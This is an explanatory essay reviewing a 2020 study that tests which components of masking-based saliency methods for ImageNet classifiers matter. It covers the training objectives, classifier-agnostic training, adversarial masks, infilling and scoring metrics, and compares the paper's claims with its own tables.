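# Jason Phang, Jungkyu Park and Krzysztof Geras on simplifying masking-based saliency methods

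## Masking images to explain a classifier, and the classifier-agnostic approach

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), Phang, Park and Geras of New York University examined a family of methods for finding the regions of an image that a neural network relies on to classify it. They wanted to know which components of these methods improve the result and which they could remove to make a simpler method.

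An image classifier takes in an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, but its output doesn't show why it favored one class over another. A saliency map is an attempt to explain part of this with an overlay that scores each pixel by how much it matters to the classification. Research in this area usually uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million training images in 1,000 classes.

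A saliency map can help show when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow. A classifier could score perfectly on polar bears by detecting snow, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found something close to a real case. Their map highlighted the spoon and not the jar in an image of chocolate sauce, and when they blurred each by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the score more. ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures seem to contain more spoons than jars.

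### Gradients and masks

"How much it matters" can mean several things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent or to change. That choice differs between gradient-based and masking-based methods.

A gradient-based method measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a very small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and used its largest magnitude across the colour channels as the map. This is very fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network. But the derivative only describes how the classifier behaves for images very close to the original. Fong and Vedaldi point out that if the classifier is linear,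 with score w·x + b, the derivative is w for every image x, so a picture of a dog and a picture of a truck get the same map. Deep networks are not linear, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fong and Vedaldi think this explains why gradient maps are often diffuse, with strong responses in irrelevant parts of the image.

Masking-based methods make large changes to the image instead. A mask is a grid of values between 0 and 1, one per pixel. Multiplying the image x by the mask m keeps the salient pixels and hides the rest, which gives the masked-in image. Multiplying x by 1 − m hides the salient pixels and keeps the rest, which gives the masked-out image. If the classifier still recognises the dog in the masked-in image but not in the masked-out image, the mask has plausibly found the pixels the classifier relied on. The mask then serves as the saliency map.

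These two tests produce different masks. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the smallest region sufficient for the classifier is a scrap containing part of a face with whiskers. The classifier is over 90 per cent confident on this scrap, although a person would struggle to identify it. The smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from recognising the seals is much larger, because it has to include all the evidence for seals in the picture. Both tests need a penalty on the size of the mask, since otherwise the method could simply keep or delete the whole image. Phang and colleagues later checked, among other things, whether an objective needs both tests. The method also needs something to replace the hidden pixels. Black, a flat colour, noise and blur are the common choices, but each can introduce evidence of its own. For example, a green patch may suggest grass,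 and therefore the animals that usually stand on it.

### One mask per image, or a network that makes masks

Fong and Vedaldi search for a new mask for each image. They start with a coarse 28 × 28 grid, enlarge it to the size of the image, and adjust its values over 300 steps of gradient descent to sharply lower the score for the target class while removing as little of the image as possible. Each explanation therefore takes about 300 forward and backward passes through the classifier.

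Dabkowski and Gal argued that fitting a mask to each image separately is slow and produces poor masks, because each mask overfits to its image and the heavy smoothing needed to keep it sensible makes it blurry. They instead trained a second neural network, called a masker, on 250,000 ImageNet images to output a good mask for any image in one pass. Once trained, it handled more than a hundred images a second on an ordinary graphics card. This moves the heavy computation from use to training. It also moves some of the risk there, because the map now comes from a network that, as Dabkowski and Gal acknowledged, may have biases of its own. Image-by-image search is still used. The method in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025), for example, trains a small network from scratch for every mask it produces.

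### Adversarial masks

Both approaches have the same weakness. Only the classifier's output guides the mask, so any mask that changes the output in the right direction counts as a success, even if it leaves the object clearly visible.

Such masks exist because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small, structured changes to an image that people barely notice but that can completely change the prediction. A mask with fractional values can create such a perturbation by dimming scattered pixels. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a classifier confidently labels an image "tabby cat". When the image is multiplied by an adversarial mask, it still looks like the same cat to a person, but the classifier no longer recognises it. Fong and Vedaldi encountered the same problem. In one of their examples, the search produced structured swirls along the rim of a cup.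 In another, it added sharp artifacts to the sky when it should have deleted a pole.

Training a masker against one frozen classifier consistently rewards exploiting that classifier's weaknesses. Because the weaknesses are fixed, a pattern that exploits them once keeps working, and training can refine it over the whole dataset. The resulting map scores very well on the training objective but is useless as an explanation.

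Early methods tried to make adversarial masks harder to find. Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask by small random amounts, built it at low resolution, and discouraged jagged masks by penalising total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. Dabkowski and Gal kept the smoothness penalty and randomised what filled the hidden area, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. They also hoped that a network trained to generate masks would be less likely to produce adversarial patterns than a direct search for each mask. Their objective had four terms, with weights that had to be tuned by hand.

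In *Adversarial Localization Network*, a short workshop paper from 2017, Fan, Zhao and Ermon addressed the classifier's weak spots by continuing to train it alongside the masker. The masker learned to confuse the classifier while the classifier learned to label the masked images correctly, so any trick the masker found soon stopped working. When they froze the classifier, the masker easily fell back on adversarial patterns, even though it could only hide whole patches of similar neighbouring pixels and even under a heavier size penalty. With both networks training, they saw almost no such patterns. Their evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a measurement, but it points to the frozen classifier as the likely cause.

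### Averaging over classifiers

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (journal version 2020), used the same basic arrangement but justified it differently. They objected to the frozen classifier mainly because it uses only part of the evidence, so a map fitted to it will miss the rest.

They illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose every image in a dataset consists of two identical pictures side by side. One classifier could use only the left half and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A masker trained against either classifier would mark pixels in the half that classifier uses, even though both halves contain what a classifier needs. In real photographs, two good classifiers will rarely use entirely separate pixels, but they can use partly different ones.

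So Żołna and colleagues changed the target. Write S(m, f) for the score of a masker m against a classifier f. Fixed-classifier training looks for the m that maximises S(m, f) for one given f. Classifier-agnostic training looks for the m that maximises the average of S(m, f) over all possible classifiers, weighted by

p(f | D, m) ∝ p(f) · exp(−L(m, f)),

where D is the training data, p(f) is a prior that treats all classifiers alike, and L(m, f) is the loss of f on masked-out images, meaning how badly it classifies them. In the example of the double picture the two classifiers start with equal weight, so a good masker has to cover both halves.

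The weights depend on the masker. Suppose the masker covers only the left half of the image. The classifier that used the left half then does badly and loses its weight, while the one that uses the right half is unaffected and dominates the average. The masker can keep the score up only by covering the right half as well. In effect, it is always tested mainly against the classifiers that can still use what it left uncovered.

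Nobody can compute an average over all possible classifiers, so the method approximates it by training the two networks in alternation. The classifier starts as a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Update the classifier with one small gradient step on its classification loss, giving equal weight to clean images and to the same images masked out by the current masker.
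2. Store a copy of the updated classifier in a pool.
3. Draw one classifier from the pool. The newest copy has a 50 per cent chance, and the older copies share the other 50 per cent equally.
4. Update the masker with one gradient step that raises its score against the classifier just drawn.
5. Thin the pool. The main version saves one copy every 100 iterations, and when the pool reaches 30 it discards one at random.

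Step 1 includes clean images because a classifier trained only on masked images might get worse at classifying ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues had trained theirs on masked images alone, but Żołna and colleagues found in early trials that the mixture worked better. They conjecture that the masked-out half pushes the classifier to use new evidence, while the clean half keeps it performing well.

The loop is only loosely linked to the formula. The link rests on earlier theoretical work showing that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, behaves roughly like sampling from a distribution of the kind above. But the pool holds at most 30 snapshots, all from one training run of the same pretrained network, so it is a narrow sample of "all possible classifiers".

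### Why the masker maximises entropy

The masker's score has one term that rewards removing evidence and another that charges for size:

S(m, f) = average over images of [ H(f((1 − m(x)) ⊙ x)) − λ‖m(x)‖₁ ]

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, ‖m(x)‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the mask's area is penalized. H is the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it gives all 1,000 classes equal probability.

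The masker is trained to maximise the entropy of the classifier's prediction on the masked image, rather than the more obvious choice, the classification loss. A masker can lower the probability of the correct class, and so raise the classification loss, just by shifting the prediction to a similar class. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, for example, so a mask could make the classifier mistake one terrier for another while leaving an obvious dog in the picture. That would do little to raise entropy, because a classifier that is confident about the wrong breed still has low entropy. To achieve high entropy, the mask has to remove the evidence for any class. Entropy can also be computed without a label for the image.

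In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) adapted a trained masker from images to DNA sequences. They still maximise entropy on the masked-out input, but with a frozen classifier. When they showed that classifier only the parts the masker had rated unimportant, its balanced accuracy at identifying the genus fell from 71.7 to 5.7 per cent.

Żołna and colleagues apply the size penalty only when masking out part of the image changes the classifier's prediction. They set λ so that the masker marks about half the pixels of an average image as relevant, which is a good deal more than a minimal explanation would need.

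### What the classifier-agnostic masker scored

Phang, Park and Geras compare maskers by localization error. They turn each saliency map into a box by keeping the pixels at or above the map's mean value, taking the largest connected region, and drawing the tightest rectangle around it. They then measure how well this rectangle matches the boxes that people drew around the objects, using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The map succeeds if this exceeds 0.5 for at least one human-drawn box. Localization error is the percentage of images on which the map fails, and it doesn't depend on the classifier's label.

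Żołna and colleagues trained the same masker with different rules for which classifiers stay in the pool. They also varied whether the masker's encoder, which extracts features from the image, shares weights with the classifier or is a separate network.

| Classifiers in the pool | Localization error, shared encoder | Localization error, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| First only (frozen) | 53.5 | 55.5 |
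| First and latest | 41.3 | not reported |
| Latest only | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Up to 30, one saved every 1,000 iterations | 36.2 | not reported |
| Up to 30, one saved every 100 iterations | 36.1 | 46.8 |

In the main comparison, the frozen-classifier result is 53.5 and the full method's is 36.1. Ten trainings of the full method from different random starts all landed between 36.0 and 36.3, so the difference is not due to a lucky run. The frozen-classifier result is also worse than the 46.3 that Dabkowski and Gal had measured without a masker, using a rectangle placed in the middle of every image and covering half its area.

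But the error is already 36.5 when the masker is trained against only the current classifier, with no stored copies. Of the 17.4 points between the frozen classifier and the full method, continued training of the classifier accounts for 17.0 and the pool of stored copies for 0.4. Another masker in the same paper, also trained on all classes against only the latest classifier, scored 36.9, so the pool's effect may be slightly larger, though still small. With a separate encoder, the pool again accounts for 0.4 points.

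The row for the first and latest classifiers together is hard to reconcile with the idea that the improvement comes from averaging over classifiers. Adding the frozen original to the current classifier makes the pool larger but the result nearly five points worse. This is probably because the sampling rule draws about half of the masker's updates from the frozen network, where adversarial patterns still work. The formula would have given that network very little weight because it performs poorly on masked-out images, but sampling at fixed odds doesn't take this into account.

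This doesn't refute the argument from the double picture. A single classifier that keeps training on masked-out images will also learn to use the right half once the left half is masked, so the latest classifier alone can provide over time much of what the pool was meant to provide at once. The numbers do show that the classifier has to keep training. Sharing the encoder also matters a great deal. It adds only 2 points when the classifier is frozen but nearly 11 with the full pool, and the averaging argument for the method doesn't explain why.

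Maximising entropy rather than classification loss matters most when the classifier is weakest. With a frozen classifier, the localization error was 53.5 for entropy and 75.9 for classification loss. With the pool of classifiers, the errors were 36.1 and 37.3.

Other measurements also indicate that the frozen-classifier masks were adversarial. Their total variation was almost three times that of the classifier-agnostic masks (7,000 against 2,500), although neither masker had a smoothness penalty. Phang, Park and Geras also tried the masked images on 37 other convolutional networks. Most of these failed on the images masked out by the frozen-classifier masker, but accuracy rose dramatically after a simple algorithm filled in the hidden areas from the surrounding pixels, so the evidence was still in the images. Filling in the hidden areas did not help with images from the classifier-agnostic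 masker.

That masker also worked on kinds of object that were not in its training set. Trained on 500 of the 1,000 classes, it had errors of about 39 on groups of those classes and between 39.5 and 43.1 on groups of other classes. This is useful for finding objects, but it also suggests a limitation of the approach. As Żołna and colleagues concede at the outset, a map designed to hold for any classifier no longer shows how a particular one works.

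Dabkowski and Gal trained their masker against a frozen ResNet-50, and its localization error was 36.7, barely worse than the classifier-agnostic masker's 36.1. A masker trained against a frozen classifier therefore need not have an error as high as 53.5. The masker with that error lacked the smoothness penalty and randomised backgrounds that Dabkowski and Gal used, and they also told theirs the correct class of each image. Letting the classifier learn replaced all these aids and left one penalty to tune, but it did not show that a masker that already has them gains much from a classifier that keeps learning.

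Phang and colleagues were well placed to test that. Geras co-wrote both papers, and Żołna and colleagues thank Phang for reviewing their code. Phang and colleagues ran their experiments with a modified copy of that code, training some maskers against a frozen classifier and others against a changing pool of classifiers.

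## Which components mattered and which proved unnecessary

Earlier papers on masking had each combined several ideas and scored the result in their own way, which made it hard to tell which ideas had helped. Phang, Park and Geras therefore wrote these methods as special cases of one formula, so that they could change one part at a time. Given an image x of class y and a classifier F, the aim is to find the mask m that minimises

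λₒ · Lₒ(F(x ⊙ (1 − m)), y) + λᵢ · Lᵢ(F(x ⊙ m), y) + R(m).

The masked-out loss, Lₒ, is low when the classifier fails on the masked-out image. Phang and colleagues tried two versions of it: one minimises the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and the other, used earlier by Żołna and colleagues, maximises the entropy of the prediction. The masked-in loss, Lᵢ, is the ordinary classification loss, −log p(y), which is low when the classifier still recognises the object from the pixels that the mask keeps. Phang and colleagues tested each loss alone, giving it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, and then tested both together with λₒ and λᵢ set to 0.5.

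R(m) holds the two penalties:

R(m) = λ‖m‖₁ + μ · TV(m).

The first penalises the mask's size and the second penalises its roughness. TV(m) is the total variation, which Phang and colleagues compute from the squared differences between each mask value and its neighbours below and to the right.

Phang and colleagues follow Żołna and colleagues in applying the size penalty only to images on which the mask already works (the classifier gets the masked-in image right or the masked-out image wrong). Otherwise the penalty would shrink masks that did not yet cover the object. When both objectives are used, each has its own size weight, and Phang and colleagues found it "highly beneficial" to tune the two separately.

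### A two-layer masker

Like Dabkowski and Gal, Phang and colleagues trained a masker to minimise this objective over many images instead of solving for each mask separately. Dabkowski and Gal had used a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it at full resolution, and theirs was about as complex as ResNet-50. The masker of Phang and colleagues is much smaller, with only two layers of convolutions, because it reuses what the classifier has already computed.

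The masker takes in activations from five stages of the classifier, ResNet-50. These activations are grids of numbers that the classifier computes on the way to a prediction, and they range from 56 × 56 near the input to 7 × 7 near the output. The masker passes each grid through a convolution, enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them. A second convolution merges the stack into a single grid, which the masker enlarges to the size of the image and maps to values between 0 and 1.

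Dabkowski and Gal's masker also required the target class as an input. Phang, Park and Geras removed this input because people often want explanations for unlabelled images, though training still uses labels for the masked-in loss. As a result, the masker produces only one mask per image, so in a picture of a dog and a cat it cannot show separately which parts support "dog" and which support "cat".

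### Testing one choice at a time

Phang and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and carried the setting with the lowest localization error into the next round. They did this both for a fixed classifier and for classifier-agnostic training, which uses a changing pool of classifiers. They measured the error on 50,000 images held out from the training set, 50 per class, and saved the official validation images for the end.

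A cascade needs far fewer training runs than trying every combination, but it can miss components that only work well together. Phang and colleagues tuned the penalty weights while comparing objectives and kept them fixed in every later round, so any component added later was tested with weights chosen for a masker without it. They also give only one result per configuration. Results from Żołna and colleagues' ten repeated trainings differed by up to 0.3 points, so a gap of that size between two rows below is weak evidence of a real difference.

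### One objective or two

| Training objective for the masker | Localization error, fixed classifier | Localization error, classifier-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-out: raise entropy | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| Masked-out: lower the correct class's probability | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| Masked-in: raise the correct class's probability | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Masked-in, plus masked-out entropy | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Masked-in, plus masked-out probability | 38.0 | 33.8 |

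Combining masked-in classification with masked-out entropy gave the best results in both training setups. It improved on the best single objective by 4.0 points with a fixed classifier, but by only 0.6 with classifier-agnostic training. Part of the 0.6-point gain may come from tuning, because a second size weight gave the search more settings to choose from.

This difference makes sense if the main problem with a fixed classifier is adversarial masks. Dimming scattered pixels may be enough to confuse the classifier about the masked-out image, but the second objective requires the same mask to leave a recognisable object in the masked-in image, which is harder for an adversarial mask to do. A classifier that keeps learning already resists most of these masks, so adding the second objective helps less.

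The masked-in row is the only one where letting the classifier learn did not help at all (39.8 against 40.3). Classifier-agnostic training is meant to help because new classifiers find the evidence a mask has left uncovered. A masker trained with only a masked-in objective is not penalized for leaving evidence uncovered, so what the new classifiers find does not push it to cover more.

The text of the paper doesn't always match these numbers. Phang and colleagues write that both masked-out objectives "perform extremely poorly for a fixed classifier", but in their table one of them is the best single objective for a fixed classifier and the other is only 1.5 points behind. They also write that entropy worked better than classification as a masked-out objective in classifier-agnostic training, but in the table it did slightly worse. And they write that the masked-in objective with a fixed classifier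 had the best saliency metric, but a masked-out objective has a better value in the table. Perhaps the text describes an earlier set of runs. The claims about combined objectives, which the later rounds depend on, do agree with the table.

The table also suggests that a smoothness penalty can provide much, but not all, of the benefit of a classifier that keeps learning. Żołna and colleagues, who had no smoothness penalty, gained 17.4 points from using such a classifier. Here, with tuned penalties and the same entropy objective, the gain was 5.4 points, and with both objectives it was 2.3. For the final models on the official validation images, it was 3.9. The smoothness weights selected by the search are consistent with this. For single objectives with a fixed classifier, the search selected 0.01 or 0.05, the two highest values available, but with classifier-agnostic training it selected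 zero twice and 0.001 once.

### Which layers the masker needs

Next, Phang and colleagues trained new maskers that could read only some of the classifier's five stages.

| Stages the masker reads | Localization error, fixed classifier | Localization error, classifier-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 48.2 | 71.9 |
| 2 only | 46.4 | 65.1 |
| 3 only | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| 4 only | 36.9 | 35.1 |
| 5 only | 37.9 | 35.2 |
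| 4 and 5 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| 2 to 5 | 35.8 | 33.6 |
| All five | 35.7 | 33.4 |

The classifier's last two stages are enough. Adding the early stages provides finer spatial detail but does not reduce the error. The last two stages have coarse grids, but they come after most of the classifier's processing, so their activations reflect objects more than edges and textures.

The results suggest that three of the five stages were unnecessary as inputs. Phang and colleagues describe the best combinations as "slightly but consistently" better than all five stages, but that overstates the difference, since the classifier-agnostic improvement is 0.2 points and the fixed-classifier result is a tie. For the fixed classifier, they departed from their own rule and kept stages 4 and 5 for simplicity, which made the result 0.4 points worse.

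The masker that used only the first stage scored 71.9, which is worse than the 50.9 for a box around the entire image. Its average mask value was 0.8 per cent, so it had learned to output almost nothing, and its score doesn't really measure what that stage contains. The fixed-classifier masker that used the same stage marked 84 per cent of the image. Both had penalty weights tuned for maskers that used all five stages, and a weaker size penalty might have stopped the first from collapsing. The early stages are probably much less useful than the later ones, as the fixed-classifier results also suggest, but this test can't show by how much.

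### Filling in the hidden pixels

In every test so far, the mask left hidden areas blank. Other researchers had proposed infilling them with plausible content, both to make the classifier's input closer to a natural photograph and to make the masker more thorough. If the mask leaves a dog's ear visible, the infiller may draw the rest of the dog back in.

Phang and colleagues tried three infillers: a Gaussian blur and two neural networks, CA-GAN and DFNet, which other teams had trained to repair damaged pictures. The last row of the table adds binary masks, discussed below.

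| Infilling | Localization error, fixed classifier | Localization error, classifier-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Blur | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| CA-GAN | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| DFNet | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| CA-GAN with binary masks | 42.9 | 38.1 |

None of the methods for filling in masked areas lowered the error. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier continues to train on masked images in classifier-agnostic training. It adapts to blank areas, so filling them with natural-looking content no longer helps, and it also learns to use whatever evidence remains after masking.

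That explanation is reasonable for the right-hand column. But a fixed classifier gets no such practice, so infilling should have helped it. Instead, both neural infillers made it more than three points worse, so that result must have another cause.

One possible explanation is the quality of the infillers. The public version of CA-GAN was trained only to fill rectangular holes, as Phang and colleagues note, and masks are rarely rectangular. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested the same network under the name DeepFill, using the same PyTorch version as Phang and colleagues' released code. It used the infillers with LIME, a method that hides random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to see which patches matter. It measured how natural the altered images looked with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts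 from real and altered images (lower is more natural). Filling the patches with their average colour gave 30.5, while DeepFill gave 56.5, so DeepFill made the images less natural than flat patches did. A newer infiller called LaMa gave 6.7.

LaMa also improved the explanations. On 100 ImageNet images, the mean saliency metric (lower is better) was −1.63 with flat colour, −1.64 with DeepFill and −1.77 with LaMa. It reached −1.82 when Lindl and colleagues widened each hidden patch by three pixels. They had to do this because LaMa could rebuild hidden objects from the parts still visible at the edge of the patch. In one picture, it rebuilt three rose hips from slivers of fruit.

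These differences are small and come from few images, and LIME trains no masker. They also concern a different measure. Phang and colleagues found an improvement on the saliency metric too, from 0.11 to 0.01, when they added DFNet to classifier-agnostic training. The masks had shrunk from 46 to 32 per cent of the image, which helps on a metric that rewards small boxes but may hurt on one that requires a good overlap with the whole object. The localization error might have been lower with a size penalty retuned for DFNet. Phang and colleagues therefore showed that two infillers of their time did not improve localization in a setup tuned without them, which is a much narrower finding than that infilling is unnecessary.

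In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite view. They too described a family of methods as one general model with interchangeable parts, but they considered the replacement of hidden inputs the most critical part. They worry especially about training the masker and the classifier together with a constant fill, because the masker can then pass the answer to the classifier through the shape of the mask. Their remedy is multiple imputation, which draws several random but plausible replacements for the hidden inputs and averages the predictions.

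One of their tests puts a handwritten digit next to a picture of a piece of clothing, in random order, with the digit as the label, so any pixel the method selects from the clothing is an error. When the method selected about a tenth of the pixels, multiple imputation made fewer such errors than a constant fill. It also did better on synthetic data with 11 variables, once the method could select about as many variables as the answer depended on. But on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise a smile and the correct pixels to select were those around the mouth, it did only about as well as a constant fill. That was their test closest to ImageNet, and the result agrees with Phang and colleagues.

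The fill matters for scoring explanations as well as for producing them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 methods by how fast a ResNet-50's score falls as the most important pixels are replaced, and the ranking changed with the replacement used. They show that this happens even for a linear classifier with score w·x + b. Setting pixel i to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, which favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, which favours methods that use the gradient alone. None of the existing fills they tried, including infilling networks, both removed the information and kept the image natural. Explanations by masking therefore always depend on the fill. This includes those of Phang and colleagues, whose blank pixels are simple and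 worked well on their measure.

### Binary masks

Allowing only mask values of 0 and 1 would prevent adversarial masks from working by dimming pixels. But gradient descent needs small changes in the masker to produce small changes in the mask, and values that jump from 0 to 1 don't allow this.

Gumbel-Softmax is a way around the problem. The masker outputs a probability p that a pixel stays visible. Training then uses

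m = σ( [log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature m is almost always very close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with probability p, yet it still changes smoothly with p. A "hard" variant rounds m to exactly 0 or 1 before the classifier sees the image and uses the smooth version only to compute gradients.

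Phang and colleagues found that, with the CA-GAN infiller, this raised the error from 33.6 to 38.1 in classifier-agnostic training and from 39.4 to 42.9 with a fixed classifier. They think there was little to gain because most of their maskers already produced values close to 0 or 1.

Later methods also produced nearly binary masks without Gumbel-Softmax, but other parts of those methods push mask values towards 0 or 1. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, describe the masks from their trained masker as effectively binary, but their penalties on area and roughness together favour sharp transitions between 0 and 1. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a separate mask for each image and make the pixels compete for a limited budget, which drives most values to 0 or 1.

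The masks were already nearly binary, which explains why Gumbel-Softmax didn't help but not why it caused a loss of 4.5 points. The added randomness may have made training harder. The best temperature was 0.5, the highest of the four that Phang and colleagues tried, so a higher one might have hurt performance less.

### The recipe

From these tests Phang and colleagues derived three recommendations: to train the masker on masked-in classification and masked-out entropy together, to feed it only the later stages of the classifier, and to keep training the classifier. They say all three "meaningfully contributed" to better maps, but in their results the second only simplifies the masker and leaves its maps about as good. The first and third lower the error, though their benefits partly overlap, and someone who has to explain a particular classifier cannot use the third.

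Stalder and colleagues trained a masker for a frozen classifier with the same pair of objectives, plus penalties on area and roughness. On the VOC-2007 photographs, with the VGG-16 classifier, their masks matched human outlines on 74.6 per cent of pixels. The same masker trained with Dabkowski and Gal's objective reached 59.6 per cent, although its masks overlapped slightly better with the outlines (39.9 against 38.0). Stalder and colleagues' area penalty was also new, so the higher pixel accuracy can't be credited to the pair of objectives alone.

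### Training on ten images per class

Phang and colleagues suspected that their masker would need little training data, because it has only two layers and builds on a classifier that is already trained. They trained maskers on random subsets of ImageNet, varying the number of classes and of images per class. Every run had as many training steps as one pass through the full training set. For each setting, they used five random subsets and reported the median error on the official validation images.

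The classifier-agnostic masker had a localization error of 38.5 when trained on ten images from each of the 1,000 classes. The abstract calls this "only a 0.7-point increase", but that is relative to a masker trained for one pass over all the data, whose error was about 37.8. The fully trained masker had an error of 35.8 after 12 passes, so the increase over it is 2.7 points, as the body of the paper also states. Most of that increase therefore comes from the shorter training, not the smaller dataset.

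The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images in each. Training on 125 images from each of 100 classes (12,500 in total) gave a higher error than training on 10 images from each of 1,000 classes (10,000 in total). This is consistent with Żołna and colleagues' finding that a masker trained on half of the classes did somewhat worse on the other half. Fixed-classifier maskers also needed very few examples.

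Phang and colleagues conclude that training a masker can take little computation, which would remove the main drawback of maskers compared with gradient methods. The saving comes from making one pass through the training data instead of 12. Using fewer images doesn't shorten training further, because the masker is trained on each of the 10,000 images more than a hundred times. It reduces only the data needed to train the masker, since the ResNet-50 that supplies the masker's input activations had already been trained on all of ImageNet. The experiment doesn't show how well ten images per class would work with a classifier that had also been trained on only a few images per class.

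## How the saliency maps were scored and what the scores show

Phang and colleagues chose every setting in their component tests by localization error, which compares a box drawn from the map with boxes that people drew. They also computed other scores, which would often have led to different choices.

### The saliency metric and pixel average precision

Dabkowski and Gal proposed the saliency metric, which involves the classifier as well as the map. It starts from a box around the salient region. The evaluator cuts out the box, enlarges it to the classifier's input size, and records the probability p that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the box covers a fraction a of the image, the score is

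s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

and lower is better. Suppose the box covers a quarter of the image and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. The score is then −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.17. A box around the whole image with the same probability would score 0.22. The floor of 0.05 stops tiny boxes from earning ever more credit. Dabkowski and Gal cropped the image instead of masking it because a plain rectangle leaves no room for an adversarial pattern.

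Pixel average precision compares the map with an outline of the object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, introduced it to avoid having to choose one threshold for turning a map into a region. At each threshold τ, precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map selects. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

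PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) · [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)].

Because ImageNet has bounding boxes but no object outlines, the test uses 100 classes from another collection, OpenImages. A map with the same value everywhere scores 27.2, since objects cover about 27 per cent of the pixels. A more useful baseline is the 45.8 that Choe and colleagues obtained by placing a smooth blob in the middle of every image.

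### The final comparison

Phang and colleagues trained a final pair of maskers with their recipe and compared them with published results.

| Method | Localization error | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier-agnostic masker | 35.8 | 59.4 |
| Final fixed-classifier masker | 39.7 | 54.5 |
| Żołna and colleagues | 36.1 | not reported |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 36.9 | not reported |
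| Fong and Vedaldi | 43.1 | not reported |
| Class activation mapping (CAM) | 48.1 | 58.0 |

The classifier-agnostic masker is best in both columns, but its lead over Żołna and colleagues is 0.3 points, no more than the spread between ten runs of their method. The fixed-classifier masker, the one meant to explain a particular classifier, does worse than Dabkowski and Gal's on localization error and worse than CAM on pixel average precision.

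CAM is a much simpler method. It computes a score for the class at each cell of the classifier's last grid of activations, just before the network averages them, so there is no masker to train. Its localization error of 48.1 in the table was measured with GoogLeNet, an older classifier. When Choe and colleagues ran CAM with ResNet-50, its boxes were right on 64.2 per cent of images, an error of 35.8, which equals the best masker's. They used whichever threshold gave CAM the highest score and supplied the correct class, both of which helped it. Even so, most of the apparent 12-point gap between CAM and the best masker comes from the classifier and the threshold.

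The lead on pixel average precision is also fragile. CAM is the only competing method with a score in that column, and its 58.0 is for ResNet-50. Choe and colleagues measured 61.4 for CAM with InceptionV3.

The new maskers did worse than Dabkowski and Gal's older one on the saliency metric, where lower is better. The classifier-agnostic masker scored 0.52 and the fixed-classifier masker 0.59, against 0.32 for Dabkowski and Gal. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is because Dabkowski and Gal gave their masker the correct class. That may be part of the reason, but Dabkowski and Gal's figure is for GoogLeNet, a less accurate classifier, which should have made their score worse.

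The same classifier-agnostic configuration had scored 0.11 in the component tests. Those tests used images held out from ImageNet's training set. The pretrained ResNet-50 had probably learned from these images, which would make it unusually confident about them. A shift in the classifier's confidence can therefore change this metric more than most of the design choices did.

### Where the scores disagree

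In the component tests, the best masker that Phang and colleagues trained scored −0.03 on the saliency metric, where lower is better. A fixed box in the centre of every image, covering half its area, scored −0.09, even though the same box was used whatever the image or classifier.

Their other baseline, a box around the whole image, helps to explain this. Its area term is zero, so its score of 0.44 is the classifier's average loss. Shrinking the box to the central half lowers the score by 0.70 through the area term and adds only 0.17 to the loss, because most ImageNet photographs have their subject near the middle. On localization error, the same central box fails on 68.1 per cent of images, worse than all but one of the trained maskers. A masker can score better than the central box on the saliency metric, since Dabkowski and Gal's scored 0.318 in their own tests, where the box scored 0.645.

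Yet another configuration had the highest pixel average precision in the component tests, at 64.20. Its masker was trained against a fixed classifier with the single objective of lowering the probability of the correct class in the masked-out image. Phang and colleagues rejected this setting because it had the worst localization error of the five objectives for a fixed classifier. Training the classifier too reduced that error but also lowered the pixel average precision to 55.15. If they had selected by pixel average precision, they might not have recommended training the classifier.

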